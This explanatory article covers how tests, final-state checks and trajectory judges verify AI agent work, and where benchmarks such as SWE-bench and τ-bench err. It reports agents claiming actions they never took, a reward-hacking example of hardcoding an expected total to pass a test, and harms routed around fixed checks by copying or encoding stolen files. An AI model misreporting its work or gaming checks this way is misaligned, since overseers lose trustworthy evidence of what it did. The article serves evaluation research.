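# What external checks on AI agent work can observe, and how repeated use turns them into training feedback

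## What a check on an agent's work is and what a pass tells you

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with access to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a mail account. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops. Companies use agents to write software, research questions, answer customers and do office work. A job can take dozens of steps, and few people want to watch them all, so whoever assigned the job usually has to find out afterwards whether the agent did it properly.

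A task is one job with a starting situation and a set of requirements, and a run is one attempt at it. The trajectory is the record of the agent's actions, the results its tools returned, and its messages during the run. The final state is the condition of files, databases, accounts and applications when the agent stops. An artifact is anything the agent hands back, such as code, a document, a dataset or a proof. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to show how the trajectory and final state can differ. The agent's last message may be "Your flight has been booked", but the run succeeds only if the database holds a reservation.

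A check is any procedure outside the agent that observes some of the agent's work and returns a verdict or a score. It might be a suite of software tests, an accountant who opens the finished file, or a second language model that reads the trajectory against a list of criteria.

In this invented but ordinary example, an employee has a script that totals travel expenses but adds yen and dollars as if they were euros. She asks an agent to fix the script, look up the central bank's exchange rate for the date of each receipt, save the result as a workbook in the finance folder, and email it to the finance group. A few minutes later, the agent replies that it has done everything.

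### The parts of a check

Every check starts from an evidence channel, which is whatever the check observes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, a survey of 230 systems and 29 benchmarks, list six channels and give each one's weakness:

- Reference inputs, such as specifications, sources and known answers, allow comparison, but they can be wrong or incomplete.
- Structured state, such as a document's outline or a program's structure, shows how parts relate and leaves open whether the content makes sense.
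- Rendered output is the page or image as a person would view it. Judgments of it can be unstable.
- Runtime behaviour, which includes test results and logs, covers only the paths that somebody ran.
- Construction history is the trajectory, with gaps wherever the recording was incomplete.
- Use outcomes, such as whether the finance group could work with the file, are costly to collect and hard to attribute.

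The evaluator then turns the observation into a judgment. It may be a fixed rule, a specialist model built for one measurement (such as text recognition), a language model that interprets written criteria, or a person. A language model used this way is called a model judge, and its weighted list of criteria is called a rubric. The channel and the evaluator vary independently. For example, a layout rule and a human reviewer can both be used to check the same page, but their judgments can cover different aspects of it and be wrong in different ways. Adding evaluators helps less than one might hope because, as Wang and colleagues point out, several judges can share a blind spot.

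A decision rule then combines the judgments into a verdict. Anthropic describes rules that require every grader to pass, rules that require a weighted total to reach a threshold, and hybrids of the two. If the expense task has five equally weighted requirements and the threshold is 80%, a run that mails the workbook to the wrong people can still pass if it meets the other four.

Finally, the check's result goes to a recipient, which may be the employee deciding whether to accept the work, a developer comparing two versions of the agent, the agent itself partway through the job, or a training procedure that adjusts the model. Wang and colleagues classify checks by how the result is used, not by the type of tool. A compiler is part of evaluation when it runs under a fixed protocol, and part of the construction process when its error message changes the agent's next edit.

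### Evidence from outside the agent's own report

A check is external when its evidence does not rest on what the agent says about its work. In a trajectory, the agent's messages are claims, while the tool results are records that the environment made. Tests that the agent wrote for its own script are a mixed case because anyone can run them independently, but the agent chose what they test.

Agents sometimes report actions they never took. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) ran eight agents in a simulated shop and looked for "phantom actions", where the agent announces an action but the tool log has no matching call. The phantom-action rate ranged from 5.0% to 15.8%.

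*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), by Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, measures how much worse a judge performs when it relies on such reports. They tested judges on 100 personal-assistant runs with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria, about 30% of them unmet. They scored each judge by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the judge finds more of the unmet criteria and flags fewer met ones. A judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65. One that could inspect the final state scored 0.92, and their own system, Sauron, which inspects both state and trajectory, scored 0.96. All three used the same underlying model.

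Those judges differ in design as well as in the evidence they see, so comparing Sauron with and without the trajectory better isolates the effect of that evidence. On a smaller set of 860 criteria, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 without the trajectory. Some of those criteria came from runs with planted faults, many of which only the trajectory could reveal, so the drop may be smaller on everyday work.

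One case from the same work resembles the expense task. A user asked an agent to add a month's spending to a savings report, and the agent answered, "Done—report updated". The saved report listed an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. The first number is in the final state and the second is in the trajectory, so a judge needs both to find the error.

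### When right and wrong work look the same

Suppose the employee's check is a set of tests, and every receipt in them is in euros. One agent fixes the currency conversion and another leaves the bug in place. Their scripts return the same totals on every test, but would return different totals for a receipt in yen. Anyone who has only the test results must treat the two scripts alike, including a more capable model judge. The judge might guess from experience that agents usually fix this kind of bug, and that guess might usually be right, but it would still give both scripts the same verdict.

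*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) applies the general form of this limit to the decision whether to deploy an agent's update, and credits the argument to standard identification theory. Suppose a safe situation and a harmful one produce the same observations. Any rule that works from those observations, however sophisticated, has the same probabilities in both situations of deploying (*p*), holding back (*q*) and abstaining (*r*). Deploying is an error in the harmful situation and holding back is an error in the safe one, so the error rates are *p* and *q*. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, the larger of the two is at least (1 − *r*)/2. A rule that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in at least one of the situations.

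Behera and Payal also built 272 such pairs and ran each for 50 rounds, which gave 13,600 inputs that matched byte for byte. Nine decision rules, given the same random draws, behaved identically on both members of every pair. This confirms that the construction works, but it doesn't show how often such pairs occur in real work.

Some published benchmarks include checks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. The airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, include requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that reads the fare rules and declines leaves the booking unchanged, as does an agent that returns an empty response. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that the benchmark counted the empty response as a success on these tasks. The do-nothing agent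 scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o at 35%.

In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) turn the limit into a condition on record-keeping. Evidence suffices for a claim exactly when the claim is never true in one run and false in another that leaves the same evidence. They applied the condition to 12 claims about a simulated market, such as the seller's profit and whether two arms of an experiment followed the same protocol. Final scores settled none of the claims, even when combined with transcripts, because both omit the buyer's private valuations and the rules of the experiment. Their proposed format settles all 12, but they designed it around those claims.

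More evidence can make a check more reliable, but gathering enough can be difficult. When Behera and Payal let a monitor collect actual harm outcomes after deployment, its main version reached reliable decisions within 20,000 attempted observations in only four of 18 settings. Rare groups, small differences and missing records prevented it from doing so in the others. More evidence also doesn't help if an evaluator uses it badly. On a suite of planted faults, Sanayei and colleagues gave a rival judge the whole trajectory, but it caught only 74% of the faults, compared with 97% for Sauron.

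### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a task's requirements on which a check has evidence. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde did this accounting for their shop with ten questions an evaluator might ask. The final cart could settle two of them. The transcript without the customer's hidden shopping list could settle one, the stored state of the environment seven, and the full record of the simulation all ten. The same exercise for the expense task looks like this, with a dash where a channel holds no useful evidence:

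| Requirement | Test results | Final state | Action record | Published rates | Returned workbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script totals expenses correctly | For the lists tested | – | – | – | For one list |
| The agent looked the rates up | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| The rates are right for each date | – | – | The values it received | The correct values | The values it used |
| The workbook is in the finance folder | – | Yes | The save command | – | – |
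| The mail reached the finance group | – | Yes, in the mailbox | The send command | – | – |

Tests alone provide evidence on one requirement in five, a coverage of 20%. Adding the final state raises coverage to 60%. The third row needs two channels together, because the workbook holds the rates the agent used and the bank's page holds the correct ones. Coverage is a fairly crude measure. Tests with only euro receipts would still count towards the first row, and a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as leaving the original receipts alone, has no row.

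When evidence is missing, a check can abstain by reporting that it cannot decide, which counts as neither a pass nor a failure. The verifier by Zhu and Chang returns "Inconclusive" in such cases. Sauron instead marks a criterion as unmet when its search budget runs out. Marking it unmet is the cautious choice for someone deciding whether to accept the work, but it inflates the failure count for someone measuring the agent.

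### The value of a pass in numbers

Even with evidence, a check can pass wrong work (a false accept) or fail correct work (a false reject). In one false reject that Anthropic describes, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the evaluation scored the run as a failure. Bugs in the test setup can also cause false rejects. For this reason, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, increasingly analyses transcripts as well as pass rates.

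Measuring the two error rates requires running the check on work whose quality is already known. *AgentProofBench* (2026) does this for checks on web agents. It supplies natural endings of runs, legitimate alternative solutions and failures of known types, and links each false accept to the condition the work violated.

Suppose that 30 of 100 runs are right, and that a check passes 95% of right runs and 10% of wrong ones. On average 28.5 right runs pass (0.95 × 30) and so do 7 wrong ones (0.10 × 70). That makes 35.5 passes, of which 28.5, or about 80%, are right. One pass in five is wrong although the check accepts only one wrong run in ten, because there are more wrong runs than right ones to begin with. With the same check and a different share of right runs, the answer moves a long way:

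| Right runs in 100 | Right runs that pass | Wrong runs that pass | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 9.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 51% |
| 30 | 28.5 | 7 | 80% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 5 | 90% |
| 90 | 85.5 | 1 | 99% |

Let π be the share of runs that are right, *s* the pass rate of right runs and *f* the pass rate of wrong ones. The share of passes that are right is then π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*). Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that a run is right by *s*/*f*, which is 9.5 here. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a run is right if the agent nearly always gets the task wrong, and it adds little to what one already believed if the task is easy.

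In this example, the share depends mostly on the false accept rate, *f*. Halving *f* to 5% raises the share from 80% to 89%, while raising *s* to 100% raises it only to 81%.

The planted-fault results from Sanayei and colleagues show how much real checks differ in how informative a pass is. Sauron caught 97% of faulty runs and flagged 2% of clean ones. If 30 of every 100 runs were right, about 93% of the runs it passed would be right. The rival judge in its default form, without the trajectory, caught 52% of faulty runs and flagged 43% of clean ones. About 34% of the runs it passed would be right, little better than the 30% expected without a check. These rates are for artificial faults in a suite that Sauron's own developers built, and they would differ for naturally occurring errors.

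### Judging the work and changing it

The result of a check can be used to judge finished work or to change the next attempt. The calculation above covers the first use, because the runs existed before anyone consulted the check and its error rates came from similar runs.

Passes become less reliable when the agent can retry after a failure, even if the check stays the same. Suppose the 100 runs were on 100 different tasks, 30 that the agent can do and 70 that it cannot, and the agent gets up to ten attempts at each. If every wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. About 46 of the 70 tasks the agent cannot do then end with a pass, along with practically all of the other 30, so only about 40% of the passes are right, down from 80% without retries. Real attempts are not independent. An agent that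 repeats its mistake will keep failing, which reduces the number of wrong passes, but an agent that learns from each failure what the check looks for may get more wrong work through than this calculation suggests.

In the expense task, a failure message might print the total that the test expected. The agent can then write that total into the script and pass without converting a single receipt. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score by a route its designer did not intend. Sanayei and colleagues warn that training on verdicts can reinforce it when the judge accepts the agent's claims without checking them. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026) makes the same point about faulty environments, probes and verifiers in general, where an optimizer can improve the reported result while the agent stays the same. Even without any dishonesty, a developer who tries twenty versions of an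 agent and keeps the one with the best score has fitted the agent slightly to those tests. An independent score then has to come from a holdout, which is test material withheld from both the developer and the agent.

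## What software tests show and what they miss

A software test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Much of the evidence on how well tests judge agents comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Several groups have rechecked work that passed or failed its tests, and they found many cases where the tests passed incorrect work or failed correct work.

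### From a bug report to a verdict

An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature files an issue. A developer may answer with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code (a patch) that usually comes with tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Every SWE-bench task starts from an issue that developers have already resolved this way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sets out the main steps of the grading:

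1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. The agent edits the code and submits a patch.
3. A grading program applies the patch to the old repository, adds the test files from the original pull request, and runs them.
4. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others passed before and should still pass, which guards against damage to existing features.
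5. The patch counts as correct only if all of these tests pass.

The developers' own patch, called the reference patch, always passes. Some early tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and published 500 of them in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the grading program runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks a feature covered by tests elsewhere in the repository.

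### Code that never runs and code that runs unchecked

To catch a fault, a test has to run the faulty code with an input that triggers the fault, and then look at the result that the fault spoils. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, separate two ways for this to go wrong. In a coverage gap, the tests never run the code in question. In a semantic blind spot, they run it without checking the property that matters. ("Coverage" here has the programmer's meaning, the share of code lines that the tests run, not the share of requirements.)

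The original test for one task from the plotting library seaborn has a coverage gap. The task was to write a curve-fitting function that handles missing data, and the test uses data with values missing from both columns, *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed, so the line that raises the error never ran. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added a test with values missing only from *x*, and the agent's function stopped with that error. Measuring line coverage on the developers' patch could not have exposed the problem, because the faulty branch exists only in the agent's patch.

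A test can run a faulty line of code and still miss the bug, as a task from the web framework Django shows. The code has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches did not. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so the faulty line runs and the test passes. A tool that counts executed lines would report the line as tested, but a numeric password would make it fail.

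### The arithmetic of a clean test run

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of the inputs that a program meets in real use. Suppose also that each test picks one of those inputs at random, independently of the others, and always notices a wrong result. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A fault that affects 1% of inputs therefore escapes 100 tests with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. Rarer faults need many more tests:

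| Share of inputs affected | Escapes 10 tests | Escapes 100 tests | Escapes 300 tests | Escapes 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

The same formula gives a limit on how common a fault can be after *n* tests without a failure. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the fault were more common than that, all *n* tests would pass less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on *p*. For 100 clean tests, the bound is 3%.

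Real test suites are often smaller. A text-slicing task in *Research Update*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has 26 tests. Even if those tests were drawn at random from real use, code that passed all 26 could still fail on about 11% of inputs.

The tests are not random draws, however, so the calculation is unreliable. Let *q* be the chance that a test triggers the fault. The fault then escapes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, while users still run into it at the rate *p*, and *q* can be higher or lower than *p*. For the euro-only tests of the expense script, *q* is zero, so the broken script passes any number of them. A tester who suspects the currency conversion can raise *q* by adding a receipt in yen, which triggers the fault at once even if only one real receipt in a thousand is in yen.

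Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of varied tests, because when one input misses a fault, near-copies of it usually miss it too. The number of tests passed therefore gives no upper limit on failures in use unless we know how the tests were chosen.

### Wrong patches that pass

In an early estimate of false accepts, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024, *SWE-Bench+*) manually compared 251 passing patches from a GPT-4-based agent with the reference patches and judged 78 (31%) to be incorrect, incomplete or made in the wrong part of the code. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of the benchmark, 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (22%) were incorrect or incomplete. The screening had focused on unclear descriptions and tests that reject good work, so many tests that accept bad work remained.

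Wang, Pradel and Liu first took 877 passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran all the tests in each repository, including those the benchmark leaves out. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passes. In one, the agent had written an encoder for Django session data whose output was incompatible with the existing decoder. Counting these patches as failures lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

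A tool called PatchDiff looks for faults that no existing test would catch. It gives a language model the agent's patch, the reference patch and a record of how existing tests reach the changed code. The model then writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each candidate test 20 times with both patches to remove flaky tests, whose results change from one run to the next.

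One of the patches PatchDiff exposed concerns SymPy, an algebra library whose users can switch off automatic evaluation. With evaluation off, creating the point (1, 2) crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The cause was a safety check that computes each coordinate's imaginary part. With evaluation off, Python treats the result as true whatever the coordinate is, so the check rejected real numbers. The developers changed the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. An agent called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation is off, which fixed the crash described in the issue and passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff then produced a test that creates the point (*i*, 1) with evaluation off. CodeStory's version accepts this invalid point, which the developers' version correctly rejects.

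PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference is not necessarily an error, since an issue may allow several behaviours, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51. They estimated from this sample that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by a little over 6 points. Because two-thirds of the sample remained undecided, the true figure could be considerably higher.

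False accepts also affect comparisons between agents. UTBoost has a language model write extra tests for each task, runs them on the reference patch and the agents' patches, and passes any disagreement to two human reviewers. It found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Verified and the 300-task SWE-bench Lite. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 28% of the previously passing patches in Lite and 16% in Verified.

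Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found faults in the program that reads the test log. When a test's output ran over two lines, the program could record a description such as "Tests altering of the primary key." as the name of a test. With the program repaired and the new tests added, they counted 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as correct. The corrections changed the ranks of 40.9% of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24.4% of those on the Verified leaderboard, where the top two agents became tied.

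SWE-ABS searches harder for weak tests, in two stages. In the coverage stage, a language model writes new tests from the issue and the reference patch, then loosens any that require incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. The system finds the nearby lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, measures which of them the tests run, and asks for more tests to cover the rest.

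In the mutation stage, a model writes "mutants", which are variants of the reference patch with subtle faults that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the reference patch. If a faulty mutant passes the tests from the coverage stage, the system writes a new test to reject it. If a harmless mutant fails, the system loosens the test responsible.

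Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

The model's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and adding the mutation stage raised it to 251. Blind spots were therefore a larger remaining problem than coverage gaps, although the initial tests had presumably closed many of those gaps already.

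The 19.8% figure depends on the new tests being fair. A manual inspection found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference patch, and the researchers corrected these tests before computing the main result. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The lower estimate from PatchDiff came from other agents and counted only patches that the reviewers were sure about.

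### Right patches that fail

To look for false rejects, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced a particular way of writing the solution. One task from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, is to add type information to diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the task description, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that were not in the description. For example, one SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests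 come from a pull request that fixed three.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the 500 had a serious flaw. The audit did not cover the other 362. Tasks that o3 solves reliably are less likely to have tests that reject good patches, but they could well have tests that accept bad ones, and this selection method would miss those tasks.

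OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI then audited the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the descriptions, tests and model attempts for the benchmark's 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, labelling 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and labelled 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise that share.

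Some of these flaws are tiny. One task description shows an example table-of-contents entry with one leading space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the example exactly fails.

### Errors in both directions

A benchmark can both accept wrong work and reject right work. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro found tests that were too strict, but they also judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was inadequate tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. SWE-bench Pro's tasks are harder for agents than SWE-bench Verified's, but its tests are no better at catching wrong patches. Stricter tests from SWE-ABS lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points on a 150-task sample of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

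Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, and the tests reject 10 of those and accept 10 incorrect ones. The score is 60%, which matches the true share of correct patches, but 10 of the 60 patches that passed are incorrect and 10 of the 40 that failed are correct.

Both errors arise because developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm their own change, using their own function names and the cases they had in mind. Such tests can be too strict about how the code is written and too lenient about what it does. Making them stricter risks replacing one error with the other, as the 53 unfair tasks in SWE-ABS show. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), who work at the coding-tools company Tessl, propose that benchmarks state which behaviours a task requires and which are incidental to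 the reference patch. They also want tests of general properties that many solutions could satisfy. They see the central open problem for these benchmarks as specifying what a program should do without prescribing how.

Strict tests can also reward an agent for having seen the answer. If a task requires a function name that isn't in its description, an agent that remembers the original fix has a large advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had classed as nearly impossible. In its reasoning on one Django task, the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter the tests expected.

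### Test results beside human review

A patch can work and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. In 2025, METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, four of which had passed, and found that none was ready to merge. The problems they found were as follows:

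| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent did not write adequate tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Code is hard to read, brittle or otherwise poor | 64% | 50% |

The tests separated the two groups on the first row but hardly at all on the other rows, which cover things the tests do not check. Gorinova and colleagues add that hidden tests also miss poor choices of abstraction and poor fit with the project's architecture. A rubric could include some of these requirements, but it would have its own sources of error.

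METR estimated that the passing patches would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers spent on an average task. The sample of four passing patches is very small, the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, and the time estimates are rough. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addresses some of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five models released in 2024 and 2025. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed the tests, but not whether a person or a model had written them. It also asked them to ignore whether the agents had written their own tests.

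Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

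Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke existing code or failed to fix the issue. Better tests could have caught only the last two kinds of fault. The maintainers' reviews therefore cover a broader range of faults than the false accepts that PatchDiff and SWE-ABS counted.

METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

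### The case for tests

In METR's studies, patches that failed the tests were usually wrong. All 11 failing patches in the 2025 review failed to implement the main functionality correctly. In 2026, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI found far more flawed tasks in its audit because it selected tasks that a strong model kept failing and checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch. An agent's patch may be wrong even when the tests are unfair. METR's false reject rate is also uncertain because it did not choose the 31 patches at random.

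Tests are also easy to reuse. A manual review has to start again for every new patch, whereas a test that exposes one wrong patch can be run on all later ones. The model that wrote UTBoost's tests cost about $1.60 per task, although people still had to review the disagreements. Unless a test is flaky, it gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. The maintainers in METR's study, by contrast, rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted.

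A test also checks the code itself, regardless of what the agent says about it. An agent that confidently reports a fix it never made will still fail, provided it cannot alter the tests. These qualities make tests attractive as rewards in training. A failing test supplies an input and a wrong result that anyone can reproduce. In the SymPy case, deciding whether the patch was right meant reading the definitions of several functions, but the single test with the point (*i*, 1) settled the question.

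## What the final state and the action record show and miss

Many agent tasks produce no code to test. The agent moves a file, changes a booking or sends a message, and the results stay in databases, folders, mailboxes and applications after the agent stops. Someone checking the task can inspect this final state, the record of the agent's actions, or both.

### Three ways to check work in a live system

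A fixed condition is a short program, written before the run, that checks afterwards whether an expected fact about the system is true. For the expense task, it might test whether the finance folder contains a new workbook. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it checks only the places its author thought of.

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested this weakness on harmful tasks from DecodingTrust-Arena, a collection of security tests for agents. They rewrote the instructions so that the agent caused the same harm by another route. With the original instructions, the benchmark's fixed conditions detected 7 of 8 harms in a Linux filesystem. The conditions detected none of 8 when the agent copied the stolen file to a different directory, and none of 7 when it encoded the contents first. The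 researchers chose these routes to get around the conditions, so the counts don't measure how often such misses happen in ordinary use.

Checks with fixed conditions can also mark correct work as failed. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents on desktop computers, had broken because the websites had changed. As a result, one agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

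A person or a model judge can also read the trajectory, which covers attempts, the order of events and everything the tools returned. However, a recorded command may have had no effect. CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites, includes an attack that makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The benchmark counted the attack as successful if a SLEEP command appeared in the database log, although the command can appear there without running. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

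The third method is to have a language model query the system with read-only tools. It opens files and databases and uses each result to decide where to look next. It can look in places that nobody specified in advance, but it misses anything it can't access or doesn't look for. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a checker of this kind in *VeriCUA*. In one of their cases, an agent had filled a playback queue in the right order, but only the app's database showed this. VeriCUA read the database and passed the run, while two simpler judges failed it.

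One of those simpler judges was a script that a model wrote for each task without first exploring the system. On scientific software, such scripts sometimes queried the wrong locations and accepted 21.7% of failed runs. VeriCUA, which explores the system before writing its checks, accepted 5.4%.

### Why doing nothing counted as success

τ-bench compares the final database with the one that a correct run should leave. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct final database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues counted 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks as requests of this kind, which is why the agent in the first section that returned empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks.

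When an agent should refuse a request, it is reasonable to require that the final state be unchanged, but an agent that does nothing also meets this condition. Telling a proper refusal from inaction requires other evidence, such as the reply to the customer.

The check on that evidence must also be sound. On another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, τ-bench checked whether the agent's reply contained a piece of database text, so an agent that printed the whole database would pass.

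A simple safeguard is to run the check on the untouched system first. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) do this when they validate their checkers in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*. Each checker must distinguish the starting state from a correctly completed state, which a separate agent prepares without seeing the checker's code. A refusal task would fail this test, so the designer would learn that the final state alone can't show whether the agent succeeded.

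### Effects and facts that a check can miss

A check of the final state misses effects that were undone before it ran. Suppose the expense agent turns on public access to the finance folder, uploads the workbook, and turns public access off again. The final permissions are correct, even though outsiders could have read the folder for a minute. Detecting this requires a record of the intermediate states. In their simulated shop, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde reconstruct the cart after every change by reapplying the successful tool results in order. They can then tell whether a cart was closer to what the customer wanted before the agent added too much. This reconstruction includes only the effects that the tools reported.

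Other effects appear after the check. One of Setia and colleagues' filesystem tasks involved a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. Their state-reading judge missed the harm because the keylogger's effect had not yet appeared when the judge inspected the system. Waiting longer might have helped, but the necessary wait is usually unknown.

A judge that reads only the final state can't detect deletions without a record of the starting state. In another of the filesystem tasks, the agent deleted documents, and this kind of judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, though the trajectory contained the delete command. Overwriting can cause the opposite problem, where the final state reveals a change that the trajectory doesn't. When an agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy, the trajectory showed only that it had written a card.

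VeriCUA saves a copy of the application storage before an Android run starts, so it can count what is new afterward. This matters for requests such as "take one video". In one run, the agent recorded three clips, and both simpler judges accepted the work, but VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media store.

A check also misses changes in any store it doesn't query. The browser tasks in DecodingTrust-Arena have two stores, the browser's profile and the website, but every fixed condition reads only the profile. An agent could therefore do damage on the website without triggering any of the conditions.

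The trajectory contains only facts that the agent's tools displayed. In an invented example from Setia and colleagues, an agent emails a slide deck to an internal group, as requested, but the group has a member with an outside address. The trajectory doesn't show this because the agent never listed the members. A checker that queries the group would find the address.

### What two judges found in 127 harms

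These examples leave open how often the two channels differ. To measure this for harmful actions, Setia and colleagues ran three judges with the same model, definition of harm and reasoning setting:

- The trajectory judge read the task, the agent's actions and its final message in a single call.
- The state judge had read-only tools for inspecting the system, and could not read the trajectory or the final message.
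- The combined judge had both the tools and the trajectory.

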